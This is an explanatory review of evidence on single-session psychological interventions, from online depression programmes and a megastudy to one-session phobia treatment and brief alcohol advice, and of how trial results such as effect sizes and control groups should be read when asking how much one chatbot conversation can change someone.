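# How much one chatbot conversation can change a person: evidence from single-session interventions

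## What a single session is and how its effects are measured

A single-session intervention (SSI) is a structured programme that aims to help a person in one sitting, without assuming there will be another. It may be an hour with a therapist or half an hour alone with a web page. Clinical psychologists have tested hundreds of SSIs, and some have lasting effects. *Acceptability and Utility of an Open-Access, Online Single-Session Intervention Platform* (Schleider, Dobias and colleagues, 2020) cites placebo-controlled trials in which online programmes lowered depression in young people over four to nine months. These results raise the question of how much one unplanned conversation with an AI chatbot can change a person, for better or worse.

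Some laws and risk assessments rely on the *repeated-exposure assumption*, which is that a chatbot can harm a person's mind or conduct only through many sessions. Good evidence that one session can lastingly change a belief for the worse, or lead to a harmful act, would refute it.

### From drop-out to planned treatment

One-off treatment is as old as psychotherapy. *It forced me to think in different ways about single-session therapy* (Dryden, 2018) recounts that Sigmund Freud treated a young woman, called "Katharina" in the published case, in one session in 1893, and the composer Gustav Mahler in one session in 1910. But therapists seldom planned such meetings. They usually thought of a patient who came once as a drop-out, according to *Single Session Thinking 2020* (Hoyt, Young and Rycroft, 2020).

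That view began to change in the 1980s, when the Israeli psychologist Moshe Talmon started working at a clinic run by Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, and noticed how many patients never came back. He contacted 200 of them and learned that most had got the help they wanted. Talmon and two colleagues then ran a study in which the therapist told patients at the start that they would try to do what was needed in one meeting, and asked at the end whether it had been enough. Of 58 patients, 34 chose to stop after that meeting, and more than 88% of those 34 reported significant improvement in their original complaint. This figure is less impressive than it looks because patients who already felt better had the most reason to stop.

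Talmon's 1990 book defined single-session therapy by attendance, as one face-to-face meeting with no other within a year. Schleider and colleagues define a single-session intervention by its design, as one component of a tested treatment delivered in one encounter. People can still come back after such a programme, and Dryden argues that clients get more out of the first meeting because they know more help is available. An ordinary chatbot conversation fits neither definition well, because the user can open the app again an hour later and nobody designed the conversation as a treatment.

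Clinicians study SSIs mainly because "the most common number of sessions people access is one," as the psychologist Jessica Schleider, who leads much of this research, says in Northwestern University's *When it comes to therapy sessions, sometimes just one can help*. In contrast, treatment protocols specified an average of 16.5 sessions across 443 trials of therapies for young people, according to Loades, Weisz and Beidas (2026) in *Beyond effectiveness*.

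One session can be the most common number without being what most people receive. Strayhorn, Faraone and Zhang-James (2025), in *Time on task limits psychotherapy's role in reducing the societal burden*, counted the sessions of 8,108 American patients who had a diagnosis of explosive anger and had received some psychotherapy. One session was the most common number, but only 1,446 people (18%) had just one. The median was five, and the mean was 16 because a few patients came more than a hundred times. The share who had one session was larger in other settings. At headspace, Australia's national youth service, it was about 36% of more than 60,000 episodes of care, according to figures reviewed by Allison, Bastiampillai and colleagues (2025) in *Does youth-friendly mental health care improve therapeutic engagement and psychosocial outcomes?*. In the aid programmes covered by *Counselling in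 humanitarian settings*, it was 43.9% of 14,207 clients, and ranged from under 1% to 86% across individual projects.

Researchers dispute whether these people left because they had what they needed. Hoyt and colleagues cite research in which 70 to 80% of one-time clients called the session adequate for their circumstances. Allison and colleagues cite a headspace cohort of more than 80,000 in which therapists judged that 70% still needed therapy when they left. These figures do not directly contradict each other, because the first comes from clients and the second from therapists, and the headspace cohort includes people who came several times. Still, a client's failure to return is poor evidence that the session worked.

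### Three things that "one conversation" can mean

The smallest unit is a *turn*, which is one message and the reply to it. For example, somebody asks a chatbot whether a friend was being rude, reads the answer and closes the app.

A *session* is one continuous sitting, whether it has three turns or several hundred. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a chatbot called overit, whose one session usually takes about 20 minutes and stops at 18 turns. The chatbot first gathers the story of the breakup. Then it looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and goes through the evidence for and against it. The software moves past this second phase only after a separate check by the language model has found such a belief. The chatbot then offers other readings of what happened, and finally helps the user put into words what has shifted.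 A single reply could not do all this, because the later replies depend on what the user disclosed earlier.

A person may follow the advice from a single session every day afterwards. The ABC Project, one of three half-hour online programmes for teenagers that Schleider and colleagues evaluated, ends with the user making a plan. They pick three activities that fit what they value, write down what good each might do, and name an obstacle and a way round it. A teenager who carries out the plan every day for a month has had one session and thirty days of practice. Similarly, a person can ask a chatbot once how little they should eat, or whether to stop speaking to a brother, and then act on the answer every day. Some effects of such a session cannot appear immediately. Schleider and colleagues measured agency, a person's sense of being able to act on their own problems, straight after the programme,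 but left out questions about success in reaching goals because participants had not yet had a chance to pursue them.

A rule that counts sessions scores all of these as one.

### Why before-and-after scores mislead

Measuring a session's effect requires a comparison group as well as questions before and after, because distressed people tend to improve anyway. They look for help, or volunteer for a study, when they feel unusually bad, and bad spells often ease. In the breakup trial, people scored 9.84 points lower on a 16-item scale of breakup distress about a month after using the chatbot overit than they had at the start. People who had only filled in surveys dropped by 7.26 points, nearly three quarters as much. Without that comparison group, researchers would have attributed the whole 9.84-point drop to the chatbot.

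Longer treatments have the same problem. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises a meta-analysis of supportive therapy for depression that attributed nearly a third of the improvement to spontaneous recovery and nearly half to factors not specific to any method. That leaves perhaps a fifth for the particular technique. Allison and colleagues observe that in Australian youth services, before-and-after studies may look favourable, but studies with control groups usually find no significant benefit.

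Before-and-after scores also exclude people who don't finish. Of the 539 young people who began one of Schleider and colleagues' online programmes, 187 finished. Hopelessness among those who finished fell by about half a standard deviation within the half hour, but there are no final scores for the other 352.

Questionnaires given right after a session are especially prone to bias. Someone who has just spent half an hour on a programme about hope can tell which answer its makers would like. Psychologists call such cues *demand characteristics*. The programmes add to this pressure with "saying-is-believing" exercises, in which participants write a note persuading a younger student of the programme's message, minutes before a questionnaire asks about much the same feelings. The wording of the questions can add more. In *A Digital Single-Session Intervention Platform for Youth Mental Health*,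 785 young people rated how hopeless they felt compared with before the session; 32.9% chose "much less hopeless" and 30.8% "a little less". To answer, they had to recall an earlier mood and judge the programme at the same time. Politeness cannot explain all the answers, since 12.8% reported feeling more hopeless, but without a control group it is impossible to tell how much of the reported improvement was real. Asking a week later reduces the pressure, and recording what people did is better still.

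### What the comparison group gets

A randomised controlled trial accounts for the drift by having a computer randomly assign each volunteer to the session or to a comparison group. The two groups then start out alike, on average, in severity, motivation and everything else, so any change that affects both equally cancels out when they are compared. Menzel and colleagues randomised 254 adults, 121 to the chatbot and 133 to the comparison, and the groups began with average distress scores of 35.3 and 36.0.

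The *control condition* is what the comparison group gets, and the meaning of the result depends on it. *Group arts interventions for depression and anxiety among older adults* distinguishes four kinds. Under usual care, people carry on as they were. People on a waiting list get the same treatment later. An active control is some other activity, and a placebo is a treatment without the ingredient that is supposed to work. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to an active control is a chat of equal length about something unrelated.

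The choice of comparison group can change a result a lot. In the research on depression, most of it about longer therapies, *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes a review in which treatments looked best against waiting lists or usual care and weakest against active controls. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* ran 4,281 meta-analyses on different selections of trials and also found larger effects against waiting lists than against usual care or a placebo that supplied only attention. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) write in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* that there is considerable evidence that waiting lists inflate results, but that the exact causes are unclear.

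People in overit's comparison group only completed surveys. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of challenging the painful belief, receiving 20 minutes of attention, seeing one's own "breakup recovery score", and expecting to feel better. It cannot separate these effects, and Menzel and colleagues call for a test against active controls. This is not necessarily a flaw when the question is how much a conversation can change someone. A person who turns to a chatbot gets the attention and the expectation along with the content, and may well have had no conversation otherwise.

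A session's *potency* is the average change it causes compared with a stated control condition, at a stated time afterwards. A potency figure means little without the control and the time.

### Reading an effect size

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The *effect size*, written *d*, is the difference between the treated and control groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. (Hedges' *g* is nearly the same, but corrects for small samples.) Seven days after the breakup chat, distress had fallen by 9.23 points in the treated group and 3.68 in the control group, a difference of 5.55 points. The standard deviation of people's changes was about 8 points, so *d* = 0.70. Papers often print such a figure with a minus sign because distress went down.

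The value of *d* depends on the divisor. Dividing the same 5.55 points by the spread of the scores at the start, about 11 points, would give roughly 0.5. Both calculations are legitimate, so small differences in *d* between studies deserve little weight.

By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these labels arbitrary and gives the example of a treatment that reliably cuts suicides with an effect of only 0.1. A more concrete reading comes from picking one treated person and one control person at random and asking how likely it is that the treated person did better. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. The gap between two randomly chosen people then also follows a bell curve, centred on *d* and wider by a factor of √2, so the chance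 that the gap favours the treated person is

Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Effect size (*d*) | Chance that a random treated person does better than a random control person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 57% |
| 0.36 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 69% |

The starting point is 50%, a coin toss. The 0.25 in the table is the average benefit over control conditions in *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (2025), a review by Schleider's group of 24 earlier reviews covering 415 trials. The group excluded reviews of one-off debriefings for people who have just been through a trauma, as the research blog The Mental Elf notes, so the average doesn't cover those sessions.

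A chance of 69% does not mean that the session helped 69% of people. In the breakup trial, 84.8% of the treated group and 68.5% of the controls improved at least a little by day seven. It is also impossible to tell from *d* alone whether everyone changed slightly or a few people changed a lot, which matters a great deal when the concern is harm. The formula also assumes that scores follow bell curves. When scores are lopsided, researchers can instead compare every treated person with every control person and count who did better. *Not normal* describes both this method and the formula.

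### Follow-up and retention

A *follow-up* is a later measurement of the same people, and *retention* is the share of the immediate effect that remains at follow-up. Menzel and colleagues measured distress just before the chat but not straight after it, so retention here is calculated from the seven-day effect instead. The effect (*d*) was 0.70 at seven days and 0.26 at one month, which makes retention 37%. The gap between the groups fell from 5.55 to 2.58 points on the scale, which makes it 46%. The statistical model Menzel and colleagues fitted to all the available scores gives 54%. The figure based on *d* is the lowest partly because people's changes varied more at one month, which made the divisor in *d* larger.

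Studies also lose participants before follow-up. In the breakup trial, about a third of the volunteers had dropped out by day seven (34.7% of the treated group and 30.8% of the controls). The similar rates somewhat reduce the concern that dropout biased the comparison, but people may have left the two groups for different reasons.

Retention can be low because the control group catches up, even when the treated group does not relapse. People who had used overit improved by an average of 9.2 points at a week and 9.8 at a month, while the controls' improvement rose from 3.7 points to 7.3. On these figures, the conversation mostly sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. If a session changed what people did every day, the gap between the groups could widen after the conversation, and retention would exceed 100%.

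## Ten-minute online programmes for depression

The average benefit of 0.25 comes from *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement*, an umbrella review (a review of reviews) and the broadest survey of single sessions so far. In it, 20 of the 24 reviews (83%) reported a significant benefit. That percentage is the paper's best-known figure, and people often misquote it. A subheading in Northwestern University's press release reads as though 83% of several hundred trials had succeeded, although the text below it gives the right count. The trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health then applied the figure to people in *Single-session interventions can improve mental health for 83% of patients*.

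A review counted as positive if it found a benefit on at least one outcome, and the outcomes included anxiety, depression, eating problems, substance use and whether people took up further treatment. This is a low standard, and meeting it doesn't show how large the benefit was. For depression alone, five out of six reviews were positive, according to The Mental Elf.

### What the pooled figure mixes together

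The 0.25 is an average across the 12 reviews that had combined their trials numerically. These reviews cover interventions as different as motivational talks for drinkers, exposure sessions for phobias and single yoga classes. A therapist or another person led most of the sessions. Some trials measured the outcome straight afterwards and others up to two years later, and some had not assigned people to groups at random. The 0.25 is therefore decent evidence that single sessions often have some effect, but a poor estimate of an online programme's effect on depression a month later.

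The Mental Elf compares the figure with an average of 0.34 for therapies with many sessions. The two averages come from different patients with different problems, so they don't show that one session delivers about three quarters of the benefit of a full course. Four meta-analyses compared single and multiple sessions more directly. Two found no significant difference, one favoured a single motivational session and one favoured several sessions.

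Faults in the underlying reviews also carry over into an umbrella review. Schleider's group assessed the 24 reviews with a standard checklist and found that few had been preregistered, with their methods and outcomes recorded before the reviewers saw the data. Without this step, reviewers can come to favour the outcomes with good results, and here a review needed only one good outcome to count as positive.

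Publication bias is a separate problem. Researchers and journals are less keen to publish disappointing trials, so an average of published trials may be too high. A warning sign is that small trials show bigger benefits than large ones, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only if the effect is big. Ball, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-administered single-session interventions for mental health in young people*, looked for this pattern in randomised trials of sessions that people under 25 complete by themselves. They found no sign of it for depression. For anxiety the results looked lopsided, but a formal test was inconclusive and isn't much use with only 11 trials.

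Ball and colleagues found an average effect on depression of only 0.11 across 17 trials. Their prediction interval, the range in which they expect the effects of future studies to fall, ran from a benefit of 0.42 to a harm of 0.19. At the harmful end, the young people would finish worse off than the control group, though Ball and colleagues describe the range as running from benefit to no effect. They used the earliest measurement from each trial, often taken minutes after the session, so the average is weak evidence about lasting change.

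Judgements of trial quality are themselves uncertain. An earlier version of this meta-analysis, in Ball (2024), *Exploring the Efficacy of Brief, Single-Session Interventions*, rated none of its 22 trials as having a high risk of bias. The published version rates six of its 25 trials (about 24%) as high risk. Even if all three added trials were among those six, the reviewers must have downgraded some of the original ones.

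### A trial with 2,452 teenagers

The best evidence that a short online programme can have an effect months later comes from a trial published by Schleider's group in 2022. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the group used social media to recruit 2,452 Americans aged 13 to 16 with raised symptoms of depression. A computer assigned each teenager to one of three programmes, none longer than about half an hour. The ABC Project ends with a plan for enjoyable or meaningful activities. Project Personality teaches that personal traits and symptoms can change, a belief that psychologists call a *growth mindset*. The third, a supportive programme about sharing feelings, was the control.

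Three months later, depression had fallen more in both treated groups than in the control group, with an effect size of 0.18 for each programme. This means that a treated teenager chosen at random has about a 55% chance of doing better than one chosen at random from the control group. The control group had also improved, by 0.34 standard deviations from its own starting point, compared with 0.47 and 0.43 in the treated groups.

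| Outcome, compared with the control group | ABC Project: at once | ABC Project: 3 months | Project Personality: at once | Project Personality: 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less hopelessness | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| More agency | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Less depression | not measured | 0.18 | not measured | 0.18 |

Between half and two thirds of the effect on hopelessness remained after three months. Most of the ABC Project's effect on agency had gone by then, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

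Both groups also reported slightly less restrictive eating over the previous month than the controls did (0.15 and 0.10), although neither programme was about food. The researchers did not decide to look at eating until after the trial, so this result needs repeating. If other trials find the same effect, one session can change behaviour it doesn't cover.

More than a third of the teenagers provided no three-month data. The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically, and the results for depression barely changed when they analysed only the teenagers who had provided data. The sample was also unusual, as 88% were female and about 80% belonged to a sexual minority. These teenagers may have had more to gain than most, since many had little other support during the pandemic.

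### Twelve programmes and a lesson about trout

*A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026) is a much larger test, this time with adults. A *megastudy* tests many treatments at once on the same kind of people, with the same questionnaires and control group, which removes most of the problems of comparing separate trials.

The organisers invited anyone aged 13 or over to submit an online programme lasting under ten minutes. They received 66 submissions from 50 teams, including students, clinical researchers and popular YouTubers. Reviewers, people who had lived with depression and 335 pilot testers helped narrow these down to nine. The organisers then invited a tenth from a team with a track record in the field, and added an eleventh from the company Calm Health as thanks for a donation that paid for data collection. The twelfth was an adult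 version of the ABC Project, included as an established benchmark for the new programmes, although it had not been shown to reduce depression in adults.

Participants came from two websites where people do studies for pay. To qualify, they had to score at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depression symptoms over the past two weeks. The average score was 15.4, on the border between moderate and moderately severe depression. A computer randomly assigned 7,505 people, about 500 to each programme and about 1,500 to the control group.

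The control group took a lesson about trout, with a three-minute video, a reading passage, multiple-choice questions and a writing exercise. This is a stricter comparison than the surveys in the breakup trial, because the lesson took about as much time and attention as the programmes did.

Immediately afterwards, 11 of the 12 programmes had raised agency more than the trout control had, by between 0.12 and 0.37. Nine had reduced hopelessness more, by between 0.11 and 0.18. All these differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Changes in depression could not be measured this soon, because the questionnaire covers the past fortnight.

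Four weeks later, 78% of participants answered the questions again. The table gives the results for six of the programmes and the average for all 12. Positive numbers mean that people did better than the trout group.

| Programme | What the user does | Agency, at once | Agency, 4 weeks | Depression, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal | Learns to reframe negative thoughts, then reframes one of their own | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
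| Mindful Attention Skills | Watches videos on spotting and replacing unhelpful judgements | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Personalized Intervention Recommender | Picks a symptom and gets a suggestion for further help | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Behavioural Activation (the adult ABC Project) | Makes an action plan | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| AI-Assisted Personalized Narrative | Reads a story that a language model wrote about their negative thought | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
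| Reframing Negative Thoughts | Listens to an audio guide | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Average of all 12 | | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Only the top two programmes reduced depression significantly, by 0.76 and 0.72 points on the 27-point scale. Even these results are doubtful. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With 12 programmes there are 12 opportunities for a fluke. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

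1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

(The tests were not quite independent, since all the programmes shared one control group.) Once the researchers corrected for this, neither result was significant. In an alternative analysis, which checked whether the questionnaire worked the same way in every group, a different programme, Mindful Acceptance, did best. The best of 12 noisy results also usually overstates the effect somewhat, because the top programme tends to have been lucky as well as effective.

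Some of the 12 programmes may still have had small effects, because the trial was designed to detect an effect of 0.17 for any single programme and would often miss one of 0.10. Pooling the programmes gives a more precise estimate. They reduced depression by 0.35 points more than the trout lesson did, an effect of 0.07 with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.13. With an effect of that size, a random person from the treated groups would have about a 52% chance of doing better than a random person from the control group.

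Gains in agency lasted better. Six programmes still had an effect on it at four weeks, and five of those effects remained significant after the correction. On average, about 38% of the immediate gain was left. So a ten-minute programme can detectably change how people see their own ability to solve problems weeks later, even when it barely changes how depressed they are.

The teenagers may have benefited more because they were younger, their programmes were longer, and they had responded to an advertisement on social media, whereas many of the adults were probably not looking for help. Chance could also explain part of the difference, at least for the ABC Project, whose effect was 0.18 with teenagers and 0.08 with adults. But other adult trials have also had disappointing results. *Effectiveness of single-session therapy for adult common mental disorders* (Kim, Ryu and Chibanda, 2023) describes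 a Colombian trial in which one session of behavioural activation, the approach behind the ABC Project, beat a waiting list after two weeks but not after four.

### What the trial would have found without the trout

The trout group improved by 2.99 points in four weeks, or 0.58 standard deviations. The megastudy cites a smaller average of 0.43 for longer digital treatments of depression, but that figure measures improvement relative to control groups.

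The fish are an unlikely cause of the improvement. The trial admitted only people whose scores were high on the day they applied, so some improvement was likely anyway. About 60% had also received some kind of mental health support in the previous month, such as from a therapist, a doctor or an app.

Depression scores fell by about 3.3 points after the average programme and 3.8 after the best one. Dividing by the same standard deviation gives effects of roughly 0.65 and 0.73. But the control group, who learned about trout, improved about nine tenths as much as people who took the average programme. Without that group, the researchers could have concluded from their data that ten minutes online produces a substantial and lasting improvement in depression.

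This matters for judging other programmes, because before-and-after designs are common. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022), for example, used before-and-after scores to judge programmes of five to eight minutes on the social media site. The same caution applies when users say that a chatbot cured or caused their depression, because people often start talking to a chatbot when their mood is already changing.

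### How the AI programme did

Only one of the 12 programmes, AI-Assisted Personalized Narrative, was described as using a language model. The user typed in a negative thought they struggled with, and the model wrote a story about somebody who overcame that thought. The programme then asked the user to reflect on their feelings and on how strongly they believed the negative thought.

It did about as well as the average programme at first, with a gain in agency of 0.20. After four weeks the gain was 0.01, and depression had fallen by only a quarter of a point more than in the trout group. The most successful programme was an interactive text in which users reframed a thought themselves. Its description doesn't mention a language model.

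This result tells us little about chatbots, because the model wrote a story rather than holding a conversation. Users could not clarify what they meant, get an answer to an objection or have the story changed when it missed the point. The result does suggest that tailoring a text to someone's own words is not enough to make its effect last.

### Less ready to change

In one unfavourable result, people who had done a programme were slightly less ready four weeks later to make changes to overcome their depression than people who had learned about trout (0.05). The largest drop, 0.14, was for the programme that recommended further help.

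The megastudy offers two explanations. People may have felt let down when their initial burst of motivation produced no results. Alternatively, the trout group may have been more ready because they were still waiting for something useful. The advertisement had invited them to help test a mental health resource, but they had only been given material about trout. The measure was also weak, because it consisted of two questions written for this study, one about how important change was and one about how confident the person felt, and the answers were not closely correlated.

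If the drop is real, it would be the second published case of a programme of this kind doing harm. But the drop is tiny and only just statistically significant. A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not systematically record harms. A few people could have got much worse even though the average barely changed, and the researchers would probably have missed them.

### Hope, advice and action plans

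The designers of these programmes theorise that depression makes people feel that nothing they do will help. They think a session can restore some hope and agency within minutes, that this leads the person to try something, and that doing it then improves their mood. If this is right, the session only has to start the process.

The megastudy provides good evidence for the first step, but the later steps look weaker. At four weeks, people who had done a programme did not, on average, report more helpful actions and thoughts than the trout group. The programmes that raised agency most right after the session also tended to reduce depression more later, with a correlation of about 0.46 when calculated from the published effects, but 12 programmes are too few to rule out chance. Hope was an especially poor guide to later depression, since Reframing Negative Thoughts reduced hopelessness more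 than any other programme but did not reduce depression.

Beliefs may be easier to change than symptoms. In a small trial with 104 teenagers, Ball found a large shift in the belief that personality is fixed (0.96) but almost no difference in symptoms after four weeks (0.07). The shift in belief was not significant after correction.

In the "saying-is-believing" exercises, users write advice to somebody else. This is meant to make them put the lesson into their own words and to let them be the helper instead of the person who needs help. The ABC Project combines such an exercise with testimonials from other people, teaching about how activity affects mood, and the action plan.

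*Identifying the Active Ingredients of a Behavioral-Activation-Based Digital Single-Session Intervention* describes an experiment to find out which part of the programme matters. The researchers separated the programme into teaching, testimonials and the action plan, and assigned 889 people to eight versions, one for each possible combination of parts included or left out. In this *factorial* design, every participant helps to test every part. To measure the effect of the plan, for example, researchers compare everyone who made one with everyone who did not, whatever else they received.

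Only the action plan had a significant effect of its own, reducing depression by 0.18 after two weeks and 0.12 after eight. This fits the idea that a session's effects last when it gives people something to do afterwards. The other two parts may still have had effects too small for the trial to detect. People who found the programme credible and expected to improve also improved more, so expectation may have caused some of the improvement.

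The megastudy's results make it seem less likely that the action plan is what makes these programmes work. Its own action-plan programme had an effect of only 0.08 on depression, which was not statistically significant. Before collecting data, the researchers also rated all the programmes on 12 features, including whether they used behavioural activation or cognitive reframing, and none of the features predicted which programmes worked. They noticed that the two most successful programmes each taught a single practical skill and showed people how to use it in daily life, but they call this observation speculative.

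### Shorter programmes did no worse

*Longer Single-Session Interventions May Not Be Better* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with adults that tested whether a longer programme works better than a shorter one, as it should if programmes work by teaching. In the first trial, the researchers predicted that the longer version would work better.

Among 262 lonely adults, loneliness fell more over the next eight weeks in those who did an 8-minute programme than in those who did the original 23-minute one. The difference was 0.22, with a wide margin of error (0.02 to 0.41). To shorten the programme, the researchers had cut the interactive writing exercises and kept the main messages, which were to set a goal to socialise regularly, question negative thoughts and work on communication skills. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that the short version may have been easier to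 remember, but they consider the result surprising enough to need repeating.

The other trial compared four versions of the ABC Project in 1,145 adults with symptoms of depression. The versions took about 15, 9, 5 and 3 minutes. All four included some teaching, some testimonials or advice-writing, and an action plan. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 3.3, 2.7, 3.2 and 3.0 points respectively. These falls did not differ significantly, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.29 or more.

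The four versions may have tied because none of them did much, rather than because three minutes is as effective as fifteen. There was no untreated group, and scores fell by an average of 3.1 points across all four versions, almost the same as the trout group's 3.0-point improvement in the megastudy. The questionnaires were nearly identical, though the follow-up periods differed.

Other evidence on length is mixed. Ball and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a session and its effect, but *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (2026), which covers 169 trials, found that programmes with more elements worked better. People may also use apps with many elements for weeks, so this finding may not apply to a single sitting. For now, session length does not reliably predict effect, at least among short self-guided programmes, and nobody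 has shown that this holds for a conversation of several hours.

### Whether the surroundings keep an effect alive

The effects of the same session might fade in one person and last in another because of what happens afterwards. In *When do the effects of single-session interventions persist?*, Hecht, Gosling and colleagues (2023) propose the *mindset + supportive context* hypothesis, which predicts that a new belief will last if the person's surroundings support it. They cite a national trial of a short programme that taught adolescents that intelligence can grow. The programme improved their maths grades only if their teacher believed this too.

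To test the idea over time, Hecht and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,675 students on an introductory university course. Early in the term, some students did a half-hour module that presented stress as potentially helpful, for example because a racing heart delivers more oxygen to the brain. The others had a lesson about the brain without this message. Four times during the term, students also received a short note from their instructor. Half got notes that linked the frequent quizzes to the idea that stress can be useful, and the rest got neutral notes about using the quizzes to check their progress. Every week, students rated how much stress had helped or hurt them in that day's quiz.

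| What students received | Average effect on how they saw stress (in standard deviations) | Change over the term |
|---|---|---|
| Session, neutral notes | 0.20 | Shrank from 0.22 to 0.18 |
| No session, supportive notes | 0.16 | Grew from 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Session and supportive notes | 0.35 | Grew from 0.31 to 0.38 |

All three rows are comparisons with students who had neither. Hecht and colleagues conclude that supportive surroundings can determine whether an effect fades or grows.

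On average, the session added about the same amount for students with neutral notes (0.20) as for students with supportive notes (0.19, the difference between 0.35 and 0.16). The supportive notes added their own effect. The growth over the term may also have come from the notes, since their effect grew at least as much in students who never had the session. Hecht and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample is needed to compare students who got both with students who got only the notes.

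Among students who had the session without any support, the effect shrank by less than a fifth during the term, although nobody had reminded them of the idea. The module had a much larger immediate effect on students' general belief that stress is harmful, which dropped by 0.67 standard deviations. That was more than three times the effect on how they later judged the stress of an actual quiz. The experiment did not measure whether any of this improved their mental health.

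## One session with a clinician: phobias, drinking and suicide risk

A clinician can do things in one session that a web page cannot, such as bring a dog into the room with someone who has a dog phobia. Trials of these sessions also tend to measure behaviour, including how close people will go to the dog, how much they drink and whether they attempt suicide again.

### Three hours with the feared thing

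The Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst developed *one-session treatment* for specific phobias, which are intense, lasting fears of one thing, such as dogs, heights or injections. People with a phobia avoid what they fear, so they rarely find out whether their predictions about it are right. Someone who crosses the road whenever they see a dog never learns that most dogs would have ignored them. In the treatment, the person stays near a real dog long enough to see what happens.

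Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022), in *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*, describe one-session treatment for children. The therapist and child first spend about an hour listing situations from the least to the most frightening. In a second meeting of up to three hours, they work through the list, for example from looking at a dog across the room to stroking it. At each step, the child sees that the bad thing they expected doesn't happen. The therapist demonstrates steps, questions frightening beliefs and encourages progress, and the two stay at each step until the child's fear has at least halved.

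In a trial called ASPECT, Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 268 children aged 7 to 16, most of them with severe phobias, to this one-session treatment or to the usual, longer course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), mostly at ordinary mental health services in England. The most common fears were of vomiting, dogs and injections. Six months later, a researcher who didn't know which treatment each child had been offered asked the child to approach the feared thing in ten increasingly difficult steps. The researchers used a practice arm for injection fears and imitation vomit for vomit fears.

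The typical child managed three steps at the start. At six months the average was 7.4 steps in the one-session group and 7.1 in the CBT group. The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the shorter treatment is not worse than the longer one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.4 standard deviations. One-session treatment passed easily, since even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error, CBT was better by only about half a step. One-session treatment also cost about £300 less per child.

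There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Only 149 of the children (56%) took the test at six months, partly because of the pandemic. In the one-session group 31% attended no treatment at all, as did 27% of the CBT group, which makes any two treatments look more alike. However, the result was much the same among children who received their treatment as planned (7.6 and 7.4 steps). One-session treatment also took an average of 2.2 sessions and 3.8 hours, so it was closer to CBT (5.9 sessions and 6.1 hours) than its name suggests.

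ASPECT had no untreated group, so it doesn't show how well either treatment works compared with doing nothing. A gain of about four steps is more than one standard deviation, but this is a before-and-after figure, like the large improvement in people who learned about trout. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier trial that gives better evidence that the session itself works, because one-session treatment beat both a waiting list and an educational placebo. At six months, 73% of the children in each ASPECT group still had a diagnosable phobia, although the researchers counted a child as phobic if either the child's or the parent's account indicated it.

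The evidence in adults is similar but more limited. *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* reviews six trials that compared one three-hour session with four or five sessions lasting five to eight hours in total. Anxiety fell with both, and five of the trials followed people for a year. But each trial had only 28 to 55 participants. Even the largest, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the trials could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the longer treatment.

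### A few minutes of advice about drinking

Brief alcohol advice is much less intense, and people who get it have usually come to the doctor about something else. A doctor or nurse asks how much they drink, tells them how this compares with low-risk drinking, explains the harms and helps them plan to cut down. This often takes 5 to 15 minutes with a doctor, or 20 to 30 with a nurse.

Kaner, Beyer and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations*, reviewed 69 trials with 33,642 participants for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. In the main analysis, which covered 34 trials, people who had received a brief intervention were drinking 20 grams of alcohol a week less after a year than people who had received little or no intervention, with a margin of error from 12 to 28 grams. That is about a pint of beer a week,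 or 8% of what the control group drank. Where trials had not reported a standard deviation, Kaner and colleagues assumed 167 grams, which would make the effect size about 0.12.

The review does not isolate single sessions. It counted up to five sessions as "brief" if they took less than an hour altogether, and only 29 of the 69 trials tested exactly one. But more time did not seem to help. In three trials that compared longer counselling with brief advice, the two groups' drinking differed by 2 grams of alcohol a week. The margin of error was more than 40 grams either way, so this comparison is weak on its own. Kaner and colleagues also found no relationship across trials between minutes of treatment and drinking.

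The effect hardly faded between six months (22 grams) and a year (20 grams). Other reviews are less encouraging. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included*, an umbrella review, describes an analysis in which the effect of advice given in emergency departments shrank from 0.15 in the first five months to 0.06 at a year, when it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Fresh Start* cites newer analyses of individual participants' data suggesting that brief motivational sessions affect drinking less, and for less time, than earlier estimates indicated.

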